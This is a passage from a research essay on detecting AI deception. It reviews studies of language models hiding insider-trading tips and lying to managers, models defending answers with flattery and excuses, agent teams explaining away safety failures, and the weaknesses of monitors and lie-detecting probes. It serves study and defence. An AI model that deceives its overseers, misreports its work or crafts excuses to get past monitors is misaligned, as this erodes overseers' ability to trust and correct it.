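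A larger, more recent experiment produced similar denials. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families manage a simulated investment portfolio. The models received a public recommendation to hold and a private tip about a coming merger. They could trade on the tip, and then had to report their reasons to a manager. If a model hid the tip, the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

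Models working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and 90.8% of those that did so hid it in their reports. When the manager asked, 96.5% of the models that had hidden it kept up the deception. In teams of three, where one model gathered information, a second recommended a strategy and a third traded and reported, the figure was 99.8%.

Llama 3.1 70B's private reasoning makes an innocent error unlikely. The model wrote that it had acted on the tip and needed an answer that wouldn't reveal this. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the company's potential and that the timing was fortunate. It never denied knowing about the merger but answered an easier question instead, as a careful human liar might.

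These models are well behind the best ones of December 2026, and another language model did the judging, so some of the judgments are likely wrong. The larger problem is that such a scenario may not show anything about how a model tends to behave outside it.

### The warning against anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have been too quick to conclude that AI systems scheme, or covertly and strategically pursue goals their designers don't want. It compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were delighted when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they had no estimate of how often apes would produce apt combinations by chance. When Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee,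 Nim, signed, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

In a similar, widely repeated story from AI research, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and did the browsing for it.

They also give the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. One bad call may be a mistake, so someone has to watch whether he keeps doing it to find out if he is cheating. The o3 case partly meets this standard, because Transluce counted hundreds of instances. But a player with poor eyesight would also make bad calls repeatedly, so the count alone doesn't show that o3 was lying.

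For Summerfield and colleagues, a system deceives only if it misleads someone while privately representing the facts accurately. The o3 transcripts alone don't establish this. The Llama model's reasoning comes much closer, although Summerfield and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answer. They also criticise an earlier version of the insider-trading test for inviting the behaviour it was meant to measure. Onyame and colleagues answer part of that criticism by running each condition 100 times under several sets of instructions, but they still use the same invented firm and the same tempting tip.

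One objection to the warning is that a competent deceiver would make its lies look like mistakes, so a test that requires behaviour only a liar would show will miss every good liar. This is a fair objection to treating the o3 transcripts as proof that the model wasn't lying. But the transcripts aren't evidence that it was lying either, if an improvising model would have produced the same ones.

Summerfield and colleagues rightly argue that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't affect how likely it seems. They therefore reject calls to accept weaker evidence of scheming because a scheming AI could be catastrophic. But the stakes can still affect what people do. A company can refuse to rely on a model's account of its own work without first deciding whether the model is a liar. On either reading, o3's explanation of the error is worthless to the user with the false prime.

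### Training models to admit what they did

Because questioning alone rarely works, some researchers train models to answer honestly when someone asks. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer had been true, and the model always replied honestly.

They then gave the trained model long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking flights only on American Airlines even though those flights cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always did. When the trained model had no secret objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time.

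In a further test, the researchers gave the model a harmless objective that it could mention if pressed. The trained model used this ready-made excuse in 10% to 32% of interrogations, but in three of the four tasks the interrogators still extracted as much of the real objective as before. They did best when they began with a multiple-choice question and asked for details later, because the model tended to stay consistent with an early admission. Opening with a question like "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials.

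These results are impressive for such simple training, but the secret objective was written in the model's instructions. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 will report an instruction it can still read. It doesn't show that a model could or would report a goal it had picked up in training. The model also pursued its secret objectives about as successfully after the training as before.

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for admitting when it hasn't followed instructions. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its normal answer and then, on request, reports separately on whether it followed its instructions. During training, the reward for this report depends only on its honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model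 labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted in its report that it hadn't met the requirement.

The method resembles how Levine's experts got students to confess, by making an admission seem to have few consequences. It also needs no trigger, because a developer can request a report after every answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all responses. If so, the share of violations it failed to confess was higher.

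OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed. That may well be true, but the same innocent explanation is also available for o3, and a developer has an obvious interest in accepting it. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

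Onyame and colleagues tested whether general honesty training would carry over to their insider-trading scenario. The training examples were unrelated to finance, and some taught models to acknowledge earlier dishonesty. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of all runs.

| | Alone, before | Alone, after | Team, before | Team, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 24% | 68% | 37% |
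| Also hid it in the report | 32% | 19% | 62% | 32% |
| Also kept deceiving when asked | 31% | 16% | 62% | 30% |
| Share of those hiding it who kept deceiving | 96.5% | about 84% | 99.8% | about 94% |

Persistent deception fell by about half, mostly because fewer models traded on the tip or hid it in the first place. A trained model that had already deceived its manager usually kept doing so, as the last row shows. The training may have stopped the models that were less prone to deception and left those that were more prone to it, so this comparison could understate its effect on any particular model. In a further stage, each model was trained on text it had written itself, with a small honesty-trained model guiding the training. This cut persistent deception to 6% of runs for single models and 15% for teams.

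### How people respond to an AI's explanations

Most users can't retrain a model, so they ask it to explain its answers. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick studied 72 management consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The consultants entered 4,339 prompts. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that GPT-4 defended its recommendations more strongly the more the consultants questioned them.

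GPT-4 first added statistics that supported its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. Under further questioning, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals to rapport. Some replies were plain excuses. In one, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data.

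Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer and says that a business student might also defend his work against a professor. This is a serious objection, because a model that abandoned a sound recommendation whenever someone questioned it would not be useful either. Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023. The study is therefore better evidence about how GPT-4 argued than about whether it deceived anyone. Still, the consultants were trying to check GPT-4's answer by questioning GPT-4, and it responded with more reasons to believe the answer. The researchers sensibly recommend checking facts outside the chat.

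Experiments on false explanations measure the effect on belief more directly. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them, sometimes wrongly, whether each headline was true, and they could revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason GPT-3 had written for it.

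*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports the size of the effects. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing for false headlines.

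Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This finding needs more caution, because people who already recognise a headline as false can't change their ratings much when an honest system agrees with them. The comparison with verdicts without explanations doesn't have this problem. However, GPT-3 gave its explanations with its first verdict, before anyone had objected. The experiment didn't test how people respond to an excuse after catching the system in a contradiction, so the effect of an AI's excuse on a suspicious listener remains largely unmeasured.

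Often nobody objects. Levine's *Automated Trust* opens with students who handed in work containing references that an AI had made up. In his terms, a made-up reference gives the reader no trigger for suspicion because it looks like a real one, even though a search would expose it within a minute.

Workplace research suggests a less forgiving explanation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who neglected to check AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Some of these workers may have known that the output could be wrong and had no reason to care.

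## Can automated monitors be built to resist excuses?

Developers can use an automated monitor to check an AI system's account of its own work when users don't. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the system's outputs or actions and flags suspicious ones. It will eventually detect a contradiction and receive an explanation, as the SEC's examiners did, and it will then need a way to assess how credible the explanation is.

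### Judging whether an explanation works

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) came close to testing this by asking 13 language models to explain pairs of sentences that seemed to conflict. In one example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, which makes sense if she has to fetch it for her coworkers.

The main test used 195 sentence pairs that a judge model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, had labeled contradictory. Chan and colleagues gave the judge each explanation and applied two criteria, both of which the explanation had to meet to succeed. It was effective if, together with the first sentence, it made the second sentence most likely true. It was coherent if it didn't contradict the first sentence. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 62.6% of the pairs, while the smallest model never got above 17%.

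To check whether the judge would accept any explanation on the right topic, Chan and colleagues gave it control explanations that reused words from the two sentences but did not resolve the conflict. The judge accepted about 2% of those written by a model and 6% of the 50 written by the researchers.

The judge did less well when compared with human judgments. Two of the researchers separately assessed 104 of the models' explanations and agreed on 79. The accuracy figures for those 79 imply that the judge accepted 21, including nine that both people had rejected. So it accepted about one in seven of the explanations that both people thought had failed, compared with at most one in 17 in the control. The numbers are small, but the higher rate is probably more relevant because a real excuse is an attempt to remove the conflict.

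The judge also tested only whether an explanation would reconcile the two sentences, not whether it was true. In one pair, the first sentence said that a group cooked all their food in a single large clay pot, and the second said that they used multiple clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the group had replaced the pot several times as it wore out. The judge accepted this, although neither sentence mentions a replacement. Chan and colleagues left truth out deliberately, because they were studying how models come up with possible explanations, and they expect users to verify those explanations afterwards. A monitor's job, though, is mostly to verify explanations. The flatmate's story about the canteen would probably pass both criteria whether or not he had been at work.

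The 63% success rate isn't an estimate of how often an excuse would fool a monitor. Chan and colleagues chose pairs that people disagree about. On average, only 62 of the 100 human annotators for each pair saw a contradiction. For every ten additional annotators who saw one, a model's odds of explaining the conflict fell by about 13%, so excuses for flat contradictions should succeed less often. But each model got only one attempt at each pair, and an agent facing a monitor might be able to try several excuses.

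Chan and colleagues also trained a small model by rewarding it when the judge accepted its explanations. They wanted to improve its reasoning, and it got slightly better at solving detective stories. They didn't report whether its explanations also became more persuasive. If the explanations did, a developer who rewards an agent for satisfying its monitor could accidentally train it to make better excuses.

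### Lowering the threshold for suspicion

A developer's simplest option is to have the monitor flag weaker evidence and give excuses less credit. Changing the prompt may be enough, since models' verdicts on human statements shift a lot with its wording. But those shifts mostly replaced missed lies with false accusations, which add up quickly when deception is rare.

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 100,000 tasks honestly and act deceptively in another 100. Its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest tasks and catches 90% of the deceptive ones. The table shows the result, along with the effects of two possible changes. The first lowers the threshold for flagging a task, which we assume raises detection to 98% and false alarms to 5%. The second keeps the original threshold but checks every flagged task against independent records. We assume this check clears 95% of the flagged honest tasks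 and mistakenly clears 10% of the flagged deceptive ones.

| | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| Lower threshold | 5,000 | 98 | 2% |
| Original threshold, then a check | 50 | 81 | 62% |

A monitor that sounds very accurate is therefore wrong in 11 of every 12 alarms. For at least half of its alarms to be right while still catching the same share of dishonest episodes, it could flag no more than 0.09% of honest ones.

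The lower threshold catches eight more deceptive episodes but produces 4,000 more false alarms, or 500 for each extra episode caught. If a person needs five minutes to review an alarm, catching each extra episode takes about 42 hours of work. That much work is easily justified if the agent was about to sabotage a hospital's records, but unreasonable if it had made up a page number.

Raising a monitor's threshold for flagging deception reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents under pressure, includes a detector that is very good at ranking episodes by how suspicious they are. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the episodes in which an agent had falsified something. With a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 19%, a third as many.

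These false-alarm rates are also for single turns, and an agent may take many turns to finish a task. If each turn of an honest 50-turn task had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, 39% of such tasks would raise at least one. Errors within a task are unlikely to be independent, so the real share would probably be lower, but a developer who reads "1%" as a rate per task could badly underestimate how many honest tasks will raise alarms.

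Overseers also adjust monitors to be less suspicious. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

### Checking the account against records

In the example, checking alarms against records improves their accuracy far more than changing the threshold does. The check removes 950 of the 1,000 false alarms but also loses nine deceptive episodes the monitor had caught. These results depend on the assumed error rates, which would be much worse if the records were incomplete.

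For an AI agent, the obvious records are logs of the commands it ran and the results it received. A log of o3's conversation about the prime number would have shown that no program had run, and therefore that the story about a copying mistake was false. The agent must not be able to edit the log, just as the SEC needed Madoff's trading records from someone other than Madoff.

A developer could adapt the judge in Chan and colleagues' experiment by giving it the log along with the agent's first statement. An excuse would then have to fit both to count as coherent. But an excuse can fit a log because the log contains nothing about it. For example, an agent that reports a wrong figure may claim it misread a file, and a misreading may leave no trace there.

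A stricter judge could require the log to support the excuse. Chan and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they trained their small model. An effective explanation earned the full reward if it followed from the first sentence, and half the reward if it was merely compatible with it. A lenient rule that only requires compatibility with the log lets a deceiver invent something the log doesn't cover, while the strict rule penalises an honest agent for every gap in the log. The strict rule seems better for claims about actions, such as having run a test, because a log should cover those. It would produce a lot of false alarms for claims about misunderstandings. These are guesses, but an experiment with real logs could test them fairly easily.

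The monitor can also get the agent's full account before revealing which records it will check, an approach that worked for Hartwig and Granhag's police trainees. This won't help much if the agent can find out what the company logs.

### Remembering what the agent has already explained

If a monitor reviews each task separately, an agent could use the same excuse indefinitely. To prevent this, a developer could keep a running record of each contradiction, the excuse for it and the result of any check. The monitor should record the contradiction before it reads the excuse, since people become worse at recognising a conflict once they have explained it. It is unknown whether language models have the same weakness. So far, the case for such a record rests on the research with people and on arithmetic.

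A monitor that counts contradictions can also raise false alarms. In the earlier worked example, three excused contradictions made deceit fairly likely if they were independent, but not if some honest speakers were muddled. Language models are often muddled, and they can make many claims in one task. If an honest agent makes a slip in 2% of its claims and the monitor raises an alarm at the third slip, fewer than 1% of tasks with 20 claims would raise an alarm, but about 76% of tasks with 200 claims would.

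The monitor should compare the agent's error rate with that model's usual error rate on the same kind of work. It should also note who benefits from each error, since carelessness is a poor explanation for an agent that is wrong only about whether its tests passed.

### Reading the model instead of its account

Monitors that read what an agent writes and does may also have less information to use in future, because many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). An alternative is to examine a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model is stating something false. In principle, a probe could detect that the model represents an excuse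 as untrue, however plausible the excuse sounds.

Some results are encouraging. *Telling FIBS* compared how many of an agent's steps different detectors flagged after the misbehaviour had begun, with each detector set to a 1% false-positive rate. The best probe for each agent flagged more steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, and more than the agent did when it monitored itself or reported on its own behaviour. The probes' advantage was smaller when the researchers measured performance across all thresholds in one of their two settings, where the probes performed best for two of the three largest models.

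It is hard to know what a probe has learned to detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them in character. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says, even if the character would have believed it.

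Most of the probes did well at first. But every false answer came after an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could score highly by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same instruction. In another test, they told the model to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The probe then compared a correct answer that broke this instruction by using round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones.

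The table shows how three of the eight probes, and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues built, scored on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the probe tends to get the order backwards.

| Probe | Original answers | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
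|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads its activations as it replies | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on role-play in which characters have reasons to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Seven of the eight existing probes tended to rate the wrong answer that followed instructions as more truthful than the correct answer that disobeyed them. The eighth passed this test but ranked answers backwards in others. A probe that favors obedience would be least reliable when an agent lies because someone has told it to, as with the models that researchers instructed to keep an objective secret.

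von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on cases in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. They admit that its perfect score on the obedience test is no surprise, because they designed the training to produce it. Its results with the characters are better evidence, since it hadn't trained on those. Even so, all the answers were single sentences, no model had more than 70 billion parameters, and none of the falsehoods was an excuse. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same instruction. Evidently probes can go wrong in ways that the researchers haven't identified.

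*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points to a similar problem. Its probes didn't consistently rank models' actual lies in a game. In a control, the researchers inserted replies that gave no answer at all, so no reply was more of a lie than another. The probes still separated the replies according to the preceding instructions. A high score can therefore mean that a probe has detected an instruction to lie rather than a lie.

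These findings don't necessarily conflict with *Telling FIBS*, whose probes were not among the eight that von Klinski and colleagues tested. A probe can outperform a text monitor in one set of tests even if it depends on something that just happens to accompany lying in those tests. A probe may also read the activations of a model other than the one suspected of lying. The detector in *AgentDecept* had a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process transcripts of Google's Gemini, then read GLM's activations. GLM would process any persuasive excuse in the transcript, so the excuse might affect the result.

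For now, developers can more safely use a probe to decide which claims to check than to decide which agents are lying. Most users can't use a probe at all because they can't access the activations of the commercial models they rely on.

### What people do with an alarm

Monitors usually pass their alarms to a person. Two experiments with lie-detection algorithms suggest that people are reluctant to act on accusations they haven't asked for, although in both experiments the accused were people rather than AI systems.

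von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, showed each of 2,040 people a short statement about what someone planned to do at the weekend. These judges knew that half of the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct verdict, and they knew that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers' algorithm was right 67% of the time. It flagged 81% of the lies, but also 47% of the true statements.

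The table covers three groups of 510 judges and converts the reported percentages into numbers of accusations.

| | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the algorithm's verdict | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Judges could buy the verdict for 5p | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Without the algorithm, only 19% of the judges made an accusation, and most of those accusations were wrong. Showing every judge the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the number of correct accusations and hardly changed the number of false ones, even though the algorithm flags nearly half of all true statements.

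The judges ignored most of the algorithm's "lie" verdicts. When the verdict was "lie", only 40% of judges made an accusation, whereas 87% accepted a verdict of "truth". They don't seem to have known which "lie" verdicts to ignore, because 61% of their accusations were right, about the same as the algorithm's 63%. They simply accused fewer people, and so missed more liars than the algorithm did.

Judges who paid for the verdict, about 31% of the third group, behaved quite differently. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85% of them made the accusation. They don't appear to have been more suspicious to begin with. In a fourth group, the researchers let judges ask for the verdict and then withheld it. Those who asked made accusations somewhat more often than those who didn't, 28% against 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers may therefore trust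 a monitor too much when they choose to consult it and too little when they receive its alarms unasked.

In the other experiment, participants saw how confident the algorithm was. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to rate ten statements each, about events such as surgery or a car accident, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. Each statement came with a verdict from a made-up AI system. Some participants learned that the system was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often.

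When the system called a statement deceptive, participants placed their answers an average of 19 points closer to "truth" on the 100-point scale. When it called a statement truthful, they moved only 5 points the other way. The more confident the system was in an accusation, the further their answers were from it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants overrated their own ability to spot lies, and that a confident accusation without reasons wasn't enough to overcome their truth-default.

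This pattern may be partly arithmetic, since someone who ignored the system and always answered "probably true" would differ most from its most confident accusations. Whatever the explanation, people using the more accurate system did worse than the system alone. They had a 76% chance of ranking a random true statement above a random lie, compared with 90% for the system. Setionago (2026) notes in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that the task had no real stakes and left out the conversation that would normally surround a statement.

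Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere that had a similar result. An algorithm was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

These experiments don't show that people should simply obey the monitor, because about half of the statements in them were lies, whereas a company's agents may deceive in only one task in a thousand. A reviewer of the alarms in the worked example will find that about 11 in 12 are false and that the agent usually has an innocent explanation. She will then tend to accept the next explanation too, which is reasonable on average but lets through the roughly one agent in 12 that did deceive. Telling her how confident the monitor is may not help. Showing her the claim next to the log entry that conflicts with it would probably work better, because she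 could then judge the evidence herself.

Reviewers may also be harder on AI agents than these participants were on people, because a false accusation doesn't hurt an agent's feelings or cost it a bonus. The accused couldn't reply in either experiment, so neither measured how much an excuse adds to people's reluctance.

### Adding more agents

A company could have AI agents check one another instead of depending on human reviewers. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this can reduce checking. They compared five of Anthropic's Claude models working alone and in teams where one agent managed eight programmers.

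In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. After Srinivasan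 and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems, the gap between teams and single agents shrank by 84%.

These agents came up with the innocent explanation themselves, like the SEC examiner who supposed that Madoff had good contacts in Europe. But nobody was deceiving the agents. Each was responsible for one part of the program, and none was clearly responsible for a failure of the whole.

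Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorized to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. The document alone seems to have made the agents more cautious, but it didn't lead them to test more or find more problems. This suggests that a running record of excused contradictions would also do little unless an agent or person had the job of acting on it.

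The improvement had a drawback similar to that of a more suspicious monitor. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the task so that safety and savings would conflict, and a program that catches more sepsis usually does so by treating more patients, including some who don't have it. The results therefore show that a safety lead made teams more careful, but not that it made them better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

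The same remedy worked on most models in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, so a developer can't predict from one task how a team will behave on another. Differences in testing and fixing also explained less of the gap than they had for sepsis. All five models came from one company, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also labelled the agents' behaviour. It had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to label behaviour in the bad runs as negligent. All the agents were cooperating, whereas a deceptive agent in a team with a single safety lead would have to convince only that lead.
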